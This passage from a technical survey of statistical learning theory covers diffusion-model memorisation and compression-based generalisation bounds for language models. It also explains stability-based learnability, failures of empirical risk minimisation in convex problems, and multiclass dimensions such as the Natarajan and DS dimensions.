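As t approaches zero, so does Δ_t, and nearly all the weight goes to the nearest training image. Suppose the training "images" are the numbers 1 and −1. At t = 0.01, a noisy value of 0.2 is about e^20, or 500 million, times more likely to have come from 1 than from −1. Generation therefore ends at a training image. The minimiser describes a mixture of n normal densities that collapse onto the data points as t falls, so it fails in the same way as the Gaussian mixture, on a larger scale.

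*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) tested when real networks avoid memorising their training images. The researchers trained networks with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale face photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, and generated 10,000 images at various stages of training. They counted an image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

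Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number n of training images. Memorisation began after about 300n steps. For 1,024 images that is roughly 300,000 steps, so training can stop anywhere between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps with good images and no memorisation. For 32,768 images it is nearly 10 million, and the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million. With fewer than about 330 images, memorisation starts before image quality levels off.

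The delay remained proportional to n when every step used the whole training set. At a given step, the network had then seen each image equally often whatever the value of n, so more frequent repetition of images in small training sets does not explain the result. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the exact minimiser, which changes abruptly between training images, because networks learn smooth functions first.

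Capacity had a less direct effect. Among networks with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, the wider ones started producing good images earlier and also started memorising earlier, with both times inversely proportional to width. The smallest n that left a usable window between the two therefore hardly changed. Limited capacity prevents memorisation at any training time only if n is too large for the network to represent the exact minimiser. In a simplified model with random fixed features, Bonnaire and colleagues showed mathematically that this threshold is the number of parameters. Below the threshold, a bound for the whole class has to cover the memorising network, even if training stops long before reaching it.

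### Paying for a hypothesis by its prior weight

For language models, the most informative guarantees charge each hypothesis separately instead of charging for the whole class. Before seeing the data, we give each hypothesis h in a countable class a weight π(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. As SRM does with classes, we then divide the permitted probability of failure δ among the hypotheses, so that h gets π(h)δ. For losses in an interval of length B, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

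R(h) ≤ R_n(h) + B √( [ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / (2n) ).

With M hypotheses of equal weight, this is the finite-class bound. Unequal weights tighten the bound if the learner chooses a hypothesis that had a large weight.

One way to choose the weights is to fix a code that describes each hypothesis as a string of bits, in which no string is the beginning of another. If h takes L(h) bits, the weights 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), and ln(1/π(h)) is L(h) ln 2. With 10,000 examples, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, a hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits has a gap of at most 0.19. The bound stays small even if the class contains billions of other hypotheses, as long as the chosen one has a short description.

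*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this to a learner that returns a probability distribution over hypotheses. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies such a bound to language models that grade other models' answers. Unlike the bound used in earlier work on language models, it has a free parameter that can be optimised on the data without an extra penalty.

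### From documents to tokens

A language model gives a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a vocabulary of V tokens. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the log loss cannot fall below zero, however sharply the prediction peaks. But the loss can still be arbitrarily large. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) limits it by mixing the model's prediction with a uniform distribution, which gets weight α. For V = 50,257 and α = 0.01, all losses lie in an interval of about 22 bits, and the mixing raises the loss by at most 0.015 bits per token.

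Successive tokens depend on each other, so Lotfi and colleagues treated whole documents as the independent examples, which left far fewer examples than parameters. To give the trained model a short code, they trained GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, while restricting the change in its weights to a small random subspace. The upper bound on its loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing uniformly. The bound for ordinary GPT-2 was 70.76, although its loss on held-out text was only 4.35. The compressed model had a loss of 10.53 on held-out text and often wrote ungrammatical sentences, so the guarantee applied to a model too poor to be useful.

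A year later, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treated each token as a data point. For a fixed model h, consider the expected loss on the next token given the preceding text, minus the actual loss. This difference has mean zero conditional on that text, even though the tokens are dependent. Sums of these differences therefore form a *martingale*, and Azuma's inequality bounds them much as Hoeffding's inequality bounds sums of independent terms. The prior weights then extend the bound to all models at once, with n equal to the number of tokens.

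This guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average expected loss when we redraw each next token after the contexts in the data, not the loss on new contexts. The theorem would hold for a corpus consisting of one long article, even though that corpus would provide little information about articles on other subjects. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many words can follow most contexts, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens just by remembering the original ones. They also found that an estimate of this average loss had a 97.9% correlation with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. That is weak support, because almost anything that improves with model size would correlate in the same way.

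The new bound was informative for models in use. On a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, with weights rounded to about 2 bits, it guaranteed a loss of at most 4.28 bits per token for LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and 6.39 for the 70-billion version, compared with 14.97 for guessing. The larger model fits the data better, but its code is ten times as long, which raises the penalty from roughly 1.3 bits to 4 with an interval of 20 bits.

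A bound of this size could reflect only word frequencies. To check, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of the last k tokens. The best bound for a Markov chain was 10.5 bits, at k = 1, compared with 7.6 bits for GPT-2 on the same text.

### Shorter codes

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved the inequality itself. Let C be the length of the model's code in nats divided by the number of training tokens, ignoring a negligible term for δ. In place of a penalty of order √C · ln V, they obtain

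C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C,

where Σ measures how much the loss varies around the model's own expectation and √2 comes from the mixing with uniform predictions. Rounding the weights adds a further loss. For a model with 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, which is about the best use of a fixed computing budget, they estimate a total gap of about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats, and guessing gives about 11.

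Their measurements on the Pythia family of open models used 4 bits per parameter. The bound improved with size because Σ and the rounding loss fell, but C stayed constant, since the number of parameters and the number of tokens grew together. The results leave out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because the rounding failed on it.

To make C fall as well, the code has to stop listing parameters. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training process instead. A *student* model generates candidate batches of text from its own distribution, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce. A *teacher* model, trained on real data, selects one batch so that the selected text follows the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on it. The code records only which batch the teacher selected, which takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between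 teacher and student. This divergence is small when the two distributions are close. Anyone with the code can repeat the student's training and recover the same model.

For models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter, and less as models grow. With V = 50,000 and Σ = 0.3 in Finzi and colleagues' formula, going from 4 bits per parameter to 1 reduces the gap from about 2.1 nats to 0.7. Qiu and colleagues' bounds for models with up to billions of parameters were better than those for 4-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding did no damage. Larger models also needed shorter codes to reach the same test loss.

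The same method can show when training has gone on too long. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but the length of its code grew faster than the loss fell. The bound was therefore best after about one pass. A code for the final weights at a fixed number of bits would not show this.

The guarantee applies to the student, not to the teacher or to an ordinarily trained model. Producing the code would take impossibly long, because the number of proposals grows exponentially with the divergence, but the bound requires only that the code exists and that we can calculate its length.

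Fine-tuning allows much shorter codes, because the description can start from the pretrained model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They trained a flexible teacher, then transferred its skill to a student with very few adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The bound depends only on the final student, so the teacher's size does not affect it. For mathematics, with 456,285 problems, the penalty for the code was 0.07 to 0.08, which corresponds to a description of less than one kilobyte.

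In the four subjects Zhu and colleagues tested, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's and 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy. Here the examples are whole problems, which the researchers assume to be independent. The argument also requires that the pretrained model not depend on those problems, which is hard to verify when they come from public collections.

### Storage capacity in bits per parameter

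In work on language models, "capacity" can also mean how much information a model can store about its training data. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this on hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. Random data contains nothing to generalise, so everything a model retains from it counts as storage. On such data, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

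A model with a billion parameters could therefore store about 3.6 billion bits. If it is trained on 20 billion tokens with a loss of 2 nats per token, the data contain about 58 billion bits that it cannot predict, and it can store at most 6% of them. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised ordinary text until their storage was full. With more text, they memorised less of the particular dataset and began to generalise.

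The number of bits stored per parameter depends on what the model stores and how we train it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar test with random labels to other small models and found 0.78 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or 0.7 after their weights are rounded to 4 bits.

Storage capacity measures how much a particular training procedure can store, while capacity in Vapnik's sense counts the label patterns the class can produce under any procedure. If training can store k bits about the random labels of a fixed set of n inputs, the class must produce at least about 2^k patterns on those inputs, so ln Π(n) is at least about k ln 2. This gives only a lower bound, because a better procedure might store more. For an upper bound, counting the possible settings of 16-bit weights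 shows only that the VC dimension is at most 16 times the number of parameters.

For the same reason, we cannot put 3.6 bits per parameter into the prior-weighted bound. That bound requires a code that is fixed before we see the data and that describes the trained model. Such a code can be much shorter than the storage limit, because a model need not fill its storage. Qiu and colleagues' code, for example, uses 1 bit per parameter.

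## Can a problem be learned when training averages do not converge uniformly?

A problem can be learned without uniform convergence, although not in binary classification, where a class is learnable only if the training averages converge uniformly. In 2009 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found convex problems that a simple rule learns even though uniform convergence fails and ERM can return a bad hypothesis at every sample size. They also proved that learnability in the general setting depends on *stability*. A rule is stable if its losses change little when we replace one example in the sample.

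### Hidden coordinates

Let the hypothesis h be a point in the unit ball of a d-dimensional space. An example z consists of a point x in the same ball and a list a of zeros and ones, where a_i = 1 means that we observe the i-th coordinate of x. The loss is the distance between h and x over the observed coordinates:

l(h, z) = √( Σ a_i (h_i − x_i)² ).

Minimising the risk means finding a central point for data with missing values. The loss is convex in h, and moving h changes the loss by at most the distance moved.

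Suppose that x is always the origin, and that a separate fair coin toss decides whether we observe each coordinate of each example. The best hypothesis is the origin, with a risk of 0. Each coordinate stays hidden in all n training examples with probability 2^(−n). If d is greater than 2^n, at least one coordinate stays hidden with probability above 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If coordinate j stays hidden, let e_j be the point with a 1 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere. Its loss on every training example is 0, so ERM may return it. In a new example, coordinate j is visible half of the time, so the risk of e_j is ½.

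For ten examples, 1,025 coordinates are enough. With a fixed number of coordinates, more data eventually reveals all of them. But if there are infinitely many, some stay hidden however many examples there are, so the largest gap never falls below ½.

This cannot happen if the loss depends on h only through an inner product ⟨h, x⟩, as the hinge loss does. The Rademacher bound for linear functions then gives uniform convergence in any number of dimensions.

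### A unique minimiser that fails

In the example above, ERM could also have returned the origin, so the failure might seem to be just an unlucky choice between ties. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out by adding a small term to the loss:

0.01 · Σ 2^(−i) (h_i − 1)².

The new loss is strictly convex, so there is only one empirical minimiser. In a hidden coordinate j, the empirical risk depends on h_j only through the new term, which is smallest at h_j = 1. Without the restriction to the unit ball, the minimiser would therefore have length at least 1. By convexity, the minimiser within the ball lies on the boundary and has length exactly 1. Its risk is at least

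E √(Σ a_i h_i²) ≥ E Σ a_i h_i² = ½,

because √u ≥ u for u between 0 and 1. The origin has a risk of only 0.01. With infinitely many coordinates, ERM fails in this way at every sample size.

However, the term that breaks the tie is extremely weak. If the first hidden coordinate is number 1,000, the empirical risk of the origin exceeds the minimum by less than 10^(−300).

### Why a squared penalty makes the problem learnable

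*Regularised* ERM minimises R_n(h) + (λ/2)‖h‖² for some λ > 0. In the example, any reasonable λ outweighs the tie-breaking term in the hidden coordinates and keeps the minimiser close to the origin. The method also works for every other convex loss that changes by at most the distance h moves. To see why, let ĥ be the regularised minimiser for the original sample, and h′ the minimiser after we replace z_i with a fresh example z′_i.

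1. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards, so its value at h′ exceeds its minimum, at ĥ, by at least (λ/2)‖h′ − ĥ‖².
2. The two objectives differ only in the losses on z_i and z′_i, each divided by n. Since h′ minimises the new objective, its value on the old one exceeds the minimum by at most 2‖h′ − ĥ‖/n.
3. Together these give ‖h′ − ĥ‖ ≤ 4/(λn), so the loss on any example changes by at most 4/(λn).
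4. The example z′_i is new to ĥ but belongs to the training data of h′. By symmetry, the expected loss of h′ on z′_i equals the expected loss of ĥ on z_i. The expected generalisation gap of ĥ is therefore the expected difference between the losses of ĥ and h′ on z′_i, which is at most 4/(λn).

No hypothesis is longer than 1, so the penalty raises the empirical risk by at most λ/2. The expected excess risk is therefore at most

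4/(λn) + λ/2,

which equals √(8/n) for λ = √(8/n). With 10,000 examples this is 0.028, even in infinitely many dimensions. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff had already used stability of this kind in 2002 to analyse regularised methods, including versions of the support vector machine.

We cannot explain the penalty here as capacity control, as we can in support vector machines. Even among hypotheses of length at most r, the point r·e_j has a gap of r/2 at every sample size. No fixed limit on the length works for all distributions either. The limit has to shrink to zero if x is always the origin, but it has to be 1 if x is always e_1. The penalty handles both cases because the data outweigh it in the coordinates we observe.

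### Why the key theorem still holds

Suppose the loss includes the penalty, so that the problem is to minimise the expectation of l(h, z) + (λ/2)‖h‖². Ordinary ERM learns this problem, by the stability argument, but uniform convergence still fails because the point t·e_j has a gap of t/2. This does not contradict Vapnik's key theorem, because the theorem equates one-sided uniform convergence with *strict* consistency, and ERM is not strictly consistent here.

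To check this, take λ = ½ and t = 0.2. The point t·e_j then has risk 0.11 and empirical risk 0.01. If we discard all hypotheses with risk 0.1 or less, the lowest empirical risk among the rest is at most 0.01 for every n, while their lowest risk is at least 0.1. ERM still succeeds because it returns the origin on this distribution.

The learner does not know in advance where x will be, so this is not one of the trivial problems with a dominating hypothesis that Vapnik wanted to exclude. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore suggest that strict consistency may be too strong a requirement.

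### Stability characterises learnability

A rule *asymptotically minimises empirical risk* if the expected difference between its empirical risk and the lowest possible empirical risk tends to zero as the number of training examples, n, grows, at a rate common to all distributions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a rule stable if the change in its loss on any point when one training example is replaced, averaged over which of the n examples is replaced, also tends to zero. They prove that a problem with bounded losses is learnable if and only if some rule has both properties.

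One direction follows from the argument for the squared penalty. Stability bounds the expected gap between risk and empirical risk, so the excess risk is at most this bound plus the amount by which the rule's empirical risk exceeds the minimum.

For the other direction, we start with any rule A that learns the problem, with expected excess risk at most ε(n). We then define a new rule that draws √n of the n examples at random and applies A to them.

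- *The new rule is stable.* It uses any given example with probability 1/√n. If the losses lie between 0 and B, replacing that example changes the expected loss by at most B/√n.
- *The new rule nearly minimises empirical risk.* Consider the uniform distribution on the n sample points. The risk under this distribution is the empirical risk R_n. A learns under every distribution, including this one, so from √n draws it comes within ε(√n) of the lowest empirical risk on average. Excluding repeated draws at most doubles this.

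The output of this rule is random, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also give a deterministic version. An earlier paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, proved a similar theorem for stability under deleting an example rather than replacing it.

The proof shows that the theorem is little help in designing a rule. The construction needs a rule A that already learns the problem. With 10,000 examples, the new rule ignores 9,900 of them, so if A has an excess risk of 1/√n, the guarantee worsens from 0.01 to 0.1. Stability is also a property of a rule, so we can't use it to decide whether a problem is learnable by examining the class alone, as we can with the VC dimension in binary classification.

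In principle, one procedure can learn every learnable problem. For each sample size n, it searches all maps from samples to probability distributions over hypotheses and picks the one with the smallest sum of two worst-case quantities: how far the map's empirical risk is above the lowest possible, and how much the loss changes when one example changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the procedure completely infeasible. Even with only ten possible examples and n = 20, a map has to specify an output for about 10 million samples, ignoring the order of examples.

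Stability in this average sense also does not make failure very unlikely. In one problem, ERM is stable and learns, but its excess risk is 1 with probability of order 1/√n. In binary classification, by contrast, the probability of a large excess risk falls exponentially with n. A standard remedy is to split the data into several parts, run the rule on each, and keep the hypothesis that does best on a separate held-out part. To achieve a failure probability of δ, the number of parts only has to grow like ln(1/δ).

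### How many examples ERM needs

The hidden-coordinate example needs more than 2^n dimensions, which is about 10^30 for 100 examples. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced this to 6n, or 600 for 100 examples. His construction replaces the d perpendicular directions with a set W of at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors, any two of which have inner product at most ½. Each example is a random subset V of W that contains each direction with probability ½, and the loss is

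l(h, V) = max{ ½, the largest ⟨w, h⟩ for w in V }.

At a direction w, the loss is 1 if w is in V and ½ otherwise. If n is at most d/6, there are at least 2^n directions, so with probability above ½ at least one of them is in none of the training examples. Such a direction has the lowest possible empirical risk, ½, but its risk is ¾, compared with ½ at the origin.

Making the losses smooth does not prevent the failure, and neither does a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which lacks the curvature of the squared penalty. If we limit only the range of the losses and not their steepness, ERM can fail at every sample size in just two dimensions, because the losses can have spikes at the edge of a disc that are so narrow that any number of them fit around the edge in separate directions.

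Feldman showed that ERM can need at least order d/ε examples to reach an excess risk of ε. To prove this, he included each direction in V with probability 2ε instead of ½, so that some directions stay unseen for longer. He also showed that uniform convergence needs order d/ε² examples and asked whether ERM does too.

Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that every empirical minimiser needs only on the order of d/ε + 1/ε² examples, up to a logarithm. They explain why with coins. Telling a coin with bias ½ + ε from one with bias ½ − ε takes about 1/ε² tosses, but telling a bias of ε from a bias of 2ε takes only about 1/ε.

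To find a quantity that behaves like the second kind of coin, they subtract from each loss its tangent at the best hypothesis h*:

D(h, z) = l(h, z) − l(h*, z) − ⟨g_z, h − h*⟩,

where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z at h*. By convexity, D is never negative. If h* lies inside the ball, the gradients average to zero under P, so the mean of D is exactly the excess risk of h. For a hypothesis with an excess risk of at least 2ε, the sample average of D falls below ε only with a probability that is exponentially small in εn. A union bound over a cover of about (1/ε)^d hypotheses gives the term d/ε, up to a logarithm. The tangents are linear in h, so controlling them takes order 1/ε² examples in any dimension. A further argument covers the case in which h* is on the boundary.

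The table compares the requirements for convex losses on the unit ball that change by no more than the distance h moves. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Goal | Order of the number of examples | For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Some rule succeeds | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Every empirical minimiser succeeds | d/ε + 1/ε² | 10 million |
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 100 million |

The differences come from convexity. *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) shows that without convexity, all three goals require order d/ε² examples on the same ball, so no rule has a real advantage over ERM.

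The constants in these bounds are less settled than the orders. For d = 1,000, Carmon and colleagues' theorem guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.1 with probability ¾ from about 18 million examples, while Feldman's lower bound for the same accuracy is about 310. For regularised ERM, the expectation bound √(8/n) and Markov's inequality give the same guarantee from 12,800 examples.

### Gradient descent

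In practice, people don't pick an empirical minimiser arbitrarily. They may use *gradient descent*, which starts at the origin and takes T steps of size η against the gradient of the empirical risk, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that, with the standard step size of order 1/√T and up to about n^1.5 steps, its excess risk can still be of order d/n + 1/√n. This matches the excess risk of the worst empirical minimiser, up to a logarithmic factor. Earlier results had shown only that gradient descent can need on the order of √d examples.

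Smaller steps make gradient descent stable. With n² steps of size n^(−1.5), its excess risk is of order 1/√n in any dimension. For 10,000 examples, that means 100 million steps of size 0.000001, each using the whole sample. Stochastic gradient descent achieves excess risk of the same order in a single pass through the data. It uses one new example per step, so each step follows the gradient of the true risk on average. It can succeed without even approximately minimising the empirical risk, which is consistent with the stability theorem because the theorem does not require every successful rule to be a near-minimiser.

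### When every minimiser fails

In Feldman's problem, the origin is also an empirical minimiser, and it has the lowest risk. Feldman asked whether the only empirical minimiser could be bad when the dimension is merely proportional to n. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) proves that it can. Their problem has dimension d = 6n, and with probability at least ½, every hypothesis whose empirical risk is within order n^(−1.5) of the minimum has excess risk above a fixed constant. In the older example with a unique bad minimiser, hypotheses with empirical risk very slightly above the minimum could still be good.

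Adding random linear terms to Feldman's loss is not enough to make ties break towards the bad direction, because that direction depends on the sample and averages of linear losses converge uniformly. Burla and Livni also split h into two parts. The linear terms make the first part encode which examples are in the sample. A convex term links the two parts and lowers the loss when the second part points in the bad direction for that sample.

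Their result also limits how long gradient descent can safely run. If ηT reaches order n^1.5, the excess risk can stay above a constant. For 10,000 examples, that means an ηT of about 1,000,000, ignoring constants, while the stable choice above has ηT = 100.

For losses that change by no more than h does, the excess risk guaranteed by Burla and Livni's proof is small, less than 0.006 even for the exact minimiser. The result matters because this excess does not shrink as n and d grow together.

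Regularised ERM always finds a good hypothesis whose empirical risk is within order n^(−0.5) of the minimum. Burla and Livni leave open whether all near-minimisers can fail at accuracies between n^(−1.5) and n^(−0.5).

### Replacing the sample average

When uniform convergence fails, another option is to estimate all the means by a method other than training averages. *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli* (Devale, Devulapalli and Hanneke, 2025) studies this for a countable class of 0/1 functions. Each example is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, with one entry per function. The learner knows a collection of distributions that contains P. The collection is *uniformly mean estimable* if there is a single estimator whose expected largest error over all entries tends to zero as the sample grows, for every P in the collection.

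Suppose the collection contains only one distribution, under which all entries are independent fair coin tosses. As with the hidden coordinates, some entry is 0 in all n examples, so the largest error of the sample averages is ½. But an estimator that always answers ½ makes no error.

Devale and colleagues prove that a collection is estimable if, for every ε > 0, there is a countable list of mean sequences such that every possible mean sequence is within ε of some member in every entry. The estimator goes through the list and returns the first member that is within ε + √(3 ln n / n) of the sample averages on roughly the first n entries. A member that is not within ε of the true mean sequence differs from it by more than ε in some entry. Once n is large enough, the test includes that entry and rejects the member.

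Such lists are not necessary. If every mean is either 0 or 1, one example reveals all of them, although no countable list comes close to every possible sequence. But if the entries are independent and each mean can be either ⅓ or ⅔, estimation is impossible, because any finite sample leaves a fixed chance of error in each of infinitely many entries. Devale and colleagues also prove that a countable union of estimable collections is estimable, which settles a conjecture of Cohen, Kontorovich and Weiss. No necessary and sufficient condition is known.

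They suggest minimising these estimated means instead of the empirical risk. The learner would then have to know a suitable collection that contains P, which is more than the general setting assumes. The definition also lets the speed of convergence depend on P, so estimability alone does not make a problem learnable.

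## Is there one dimension that decides learnability for every loss?

No single dimension decides learnability for every loss in the general setting. The stability theorem does not supply one, because it concerns learning rules and a dimension depends only on the class. Some losses have their own dimension, such as the VC dimension for binary labels, while others provably have none. Those proofs rule out only quantities that meet their definition of a dimension.

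### Three requirements

A dimension D assigns a whole number or infinity to every class. We can ask three separate things of it:

- It *characterises* learnability if D is finite exactly when the class is learnable.
- It *bounds sample complexity* if there is a function f, the same for all classes, such that f(D, ε, δ) examples are enough for accuracy ε with failure probability δ.
- It has *finite character* if, whenever D is at least k, finitely many points and hypotheses are enough to prove it.

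A dimension D that only characterises learnability is trivial to define, because we can set it to 0 for learnable classes and to infinity for all others. The VC dimension meets all three requirements. For instance, three points and eight functions are enough to prove that it is at least 3.

The fat-shattering dimension partly succeeds for bounded regression. Its value at each scale γ has finite character and bounds the sample size needed for an accuracy of about γ, but the value at any single scale does not decide learnability.

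### Finitely many labels

*Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2014) compares two extensions of the VC dimension to classification with k labels. Natarajan introduced both in 1989.

The *Natarajan dimension* is the size of the largest set of points for which there are two functions f and g that differ at every point and, however we choose between f and g at each point, some hypothesis matches all the choices. The *graph dimension* is the size of the largest set for which there is one function f such that, for every subset, some hypothesis agrees with f on the subset and differs from f, in any way, at each of the other points. With two labels, both equal the VC dimension.

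With k labels, the graph dimension is at least as large as the Natarajan dimension and at most 4.67 log₂ k times as large. If the Natarajan dimension is d, the number of examples needed is at least of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² and at most of order (d ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε². These bounds differ only in the factor ln k, which is about 7 for 1,000 labels. The Natarajan dimension therefore meets all three requirements when the number of labels is fixed.

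### Why some empirical minimisers fail

With infinitely many labels, two rules that both minimise the empirical risk can perform very differently. In an example from Daniely and colleagues, the inputs are natural numbers. The labels are a star and every set A of natural numbers that is finite or leaves out only finitely many numbers. For each such A, the hypothesis h_A labels every point in A with A and every other point with a star.

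Suppose the correct label is always a star. One empirical minimiser returns the hypothesis for the empty set, which is right everywhere. Another returns h_A, where A is the set of all points outside the sample. This hypothesis also makes no training errors, but it is wrong on every unseen point. If inputs are uniform on a million points, its error rate after 1,000 examples is at least 99.9%.

The class is nevertheless learnable. If some h_A is correct, a cautious minimiser predicts a star everywhere until an example has another label, which identifies A. It can err only on points in A, and only if no example fell in A. If A has probability at least ε, n examples all miss A with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, so 300 examples guarantee an error rate below 1% with probability 95%. Daniely and colleagues also bound the number of examples needed when labels are noisy.

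The Natarajan dimension of this class is 1. If f and g differ at two points, at least one of them gives the first point a label other than a star. Only one hypothesis gives the first point that label, so no hypothesis can combine it with the other function's label at the second point. The graph dimension is infinite because, for any finite set of points, the hypotheses can differ from "always a star" on any chosen subset and agree with it on the rest.

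Uniform convergence can therefore fail in a learnable problem when the loss counts errors, as well as with the convex losses of the previous section. Daniely and colleagues prove that, for classes with Natarajan dimension at least 2, the graph dimension determines up to a logarithmic factor how many examples the worst empirical minimiser needs when some hypothesis makes no errors. They suggest designing minimisers that consider only a few hypotheses for each possible target.

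### Infinitely many labels

The star example shows that a class with infinite graph dimension can be learnable. According to *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026), Nataly Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2022 that some classes with finite Natarajan dimension are not learnable. They also completed the proof that another measure, the *Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension*, characterises learnability.

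The DS dimension is the largest n for which some n points have a finite, non-empty set V of label patterns from the class with the following property. For every pattern in V and every point, V contains another pattern that differs from it at that point only. With two labels, V must contain all 2^n patterns, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension. With more labels, V can be much sparser. On two points with labels 1, 2 and 3, the six patterns

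11, 12, 22, 23, 33, 31

are enough, because we can change either label of any pattern and stay in the list. A class with only these patterns has DS dimension 2 but Natarajan dimension 1.

Such a set makes prediction hard. Suppose the correct pattern is a random member of V, and the learner knows the labels of all points except one. At least two labels are still equally likely at the remaining point, so any prediction is wrong at least half the time.

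The DS dimension has finite character because V is finite. But Lechner and Ben-David (2023) note in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning* that V has no size limit fixed in advance, whereas 2^k functions are always enough to prove that a VC dimension is at least k.

### Losses that accept several answers

Some losses count certain mistakes as correct, such as a temperature forecast that is wrong by one degree. *Characterizing the Multiclass Learnability of Forgiving 0-1 Loss Functions* (Trauger, Trauger and Tewari, 2025) extends the Natarajan dimension to such losses. Each output has a set of labels for which its loss is 0, and the *generalised Natarajan dimension* treats two outputs as different if these sets differ. It characterises learnability when all losses are 0 or 1, there are only finitely many distinct sets, and no set lies strictly inside another.

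Suppose temperatures are whole degrees from 1 to 5 and a forecast counts as correct if it is within one degree. The forecast 1 accepts {1, 2}, and the forecast 2 accepts {1, 2, 3}. Replacing 1 with 2, and likewise 5 with 4, therefore never increases the loss, and it satisfies the last condition. Two outputs that accept almost the same labels still count as fully different, because a distribution can concentrate on the labels that only one of them accepts.

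Hanneke and colleagues study problems in which each input has up to ℓ correct answers, as when a theorem has several proofs. With infinitely many labels and ℓ of at least 2, the natural extension of the DS dimension no longer characterises learnability, even if the learner sees all the correct answers in training. They construct a different dimension that does characterise it. They also prove that no dimension of finite character can do this when the number of correct answers has no fixed limit.

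Learnability also depends on whether each training example shows all the correct labels or only one. In one class, every hypothesis but one accepts the label 1 on every input, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the input. The remaining hypothesis always accepts exactly 2 and 3. One example with all its correct labels is enough to learn this class, but the class is not learnable if each example shows only one correct label, which may never be 1.

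### Estimating the maximum

Each problem so far has a suitable dimension under some restriction. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *On a learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC*, found a problem with a more fundamental obstacle, which they later named *estimating the maximum* (EMX). A learner sees points from an unknown distribution P on [0, 1] and must return a finite set with nearly the largest possible probability.

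In the notation of the general setting, an example z is a point in [0, 1], a hypothesis h is a finite subset of [0, 1], and the loss l(h, z) is 0 if z is in h and 1 otherwise. The risk is 1 − P(h). To avoid measurability problems, P must put all its probability on a countable set. Finite sets can then have probability as close to 1 as we like, so the infimum of the risk is 0.

Returning the sample itself gives an empirical risk of 0, but if P is uniform on a million points, 1,000 examples cover at most 0.1% of the probability. The learner therefore has to include points it has not seen. On the natural numbers, it can return all numbers up to the largest one in the sample. A new number exceeds the largest of n earlier ones with probability at most 1/(n + 1), whatever P is. This method fails on [0, 1] because infinitely many points lie below any positive number.

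### From a learner to a compression scheme

Suppose some rule G, given d examples, achieves a risk below 1/3 with probability above 2/3. Let m be 3d/2, rounded up. Ben-David and colleagues show that we can then compress any m + 1 points to m of them, and recover from those m points a finite set that contains all m + 1.

To see this, let S be a set of m + 1 points. Some point x in S must belong to a set that G returns for examples from the rest of S. Suppose there were no such point, and let P be uniform on S. Given any d examples from S, G would return a set that contains no unseen point of S. That set would have probability at most d/(m + 1), which is less than 2/3, contradicting the assumption about G.

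We therefore drop x. To recover it, we take the union of the remaining m points and all the sets that G returns for d examples drawn from them. This union is finite because it combines finitely many finite sets.

Whether such a scheme exists depends only on how many points the domain has. In set theory, ℵ₀ is the size of the natural numbers, ℵ₁ is the next infinite size, and so on. For a domain of size ℵ₀, we can compress two points to one by keeping the larger.

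If the domain has cardinality ℵ₁, we can compress three points to two. There is an ordering of the domain in which only countably many points come before any given point, so we can give each point a numbered list of the points before it. From three points, we keep the last in the ordering and whichever of the other two comes later on its list. The dropped point is among the finitely many earlier entries on that list.

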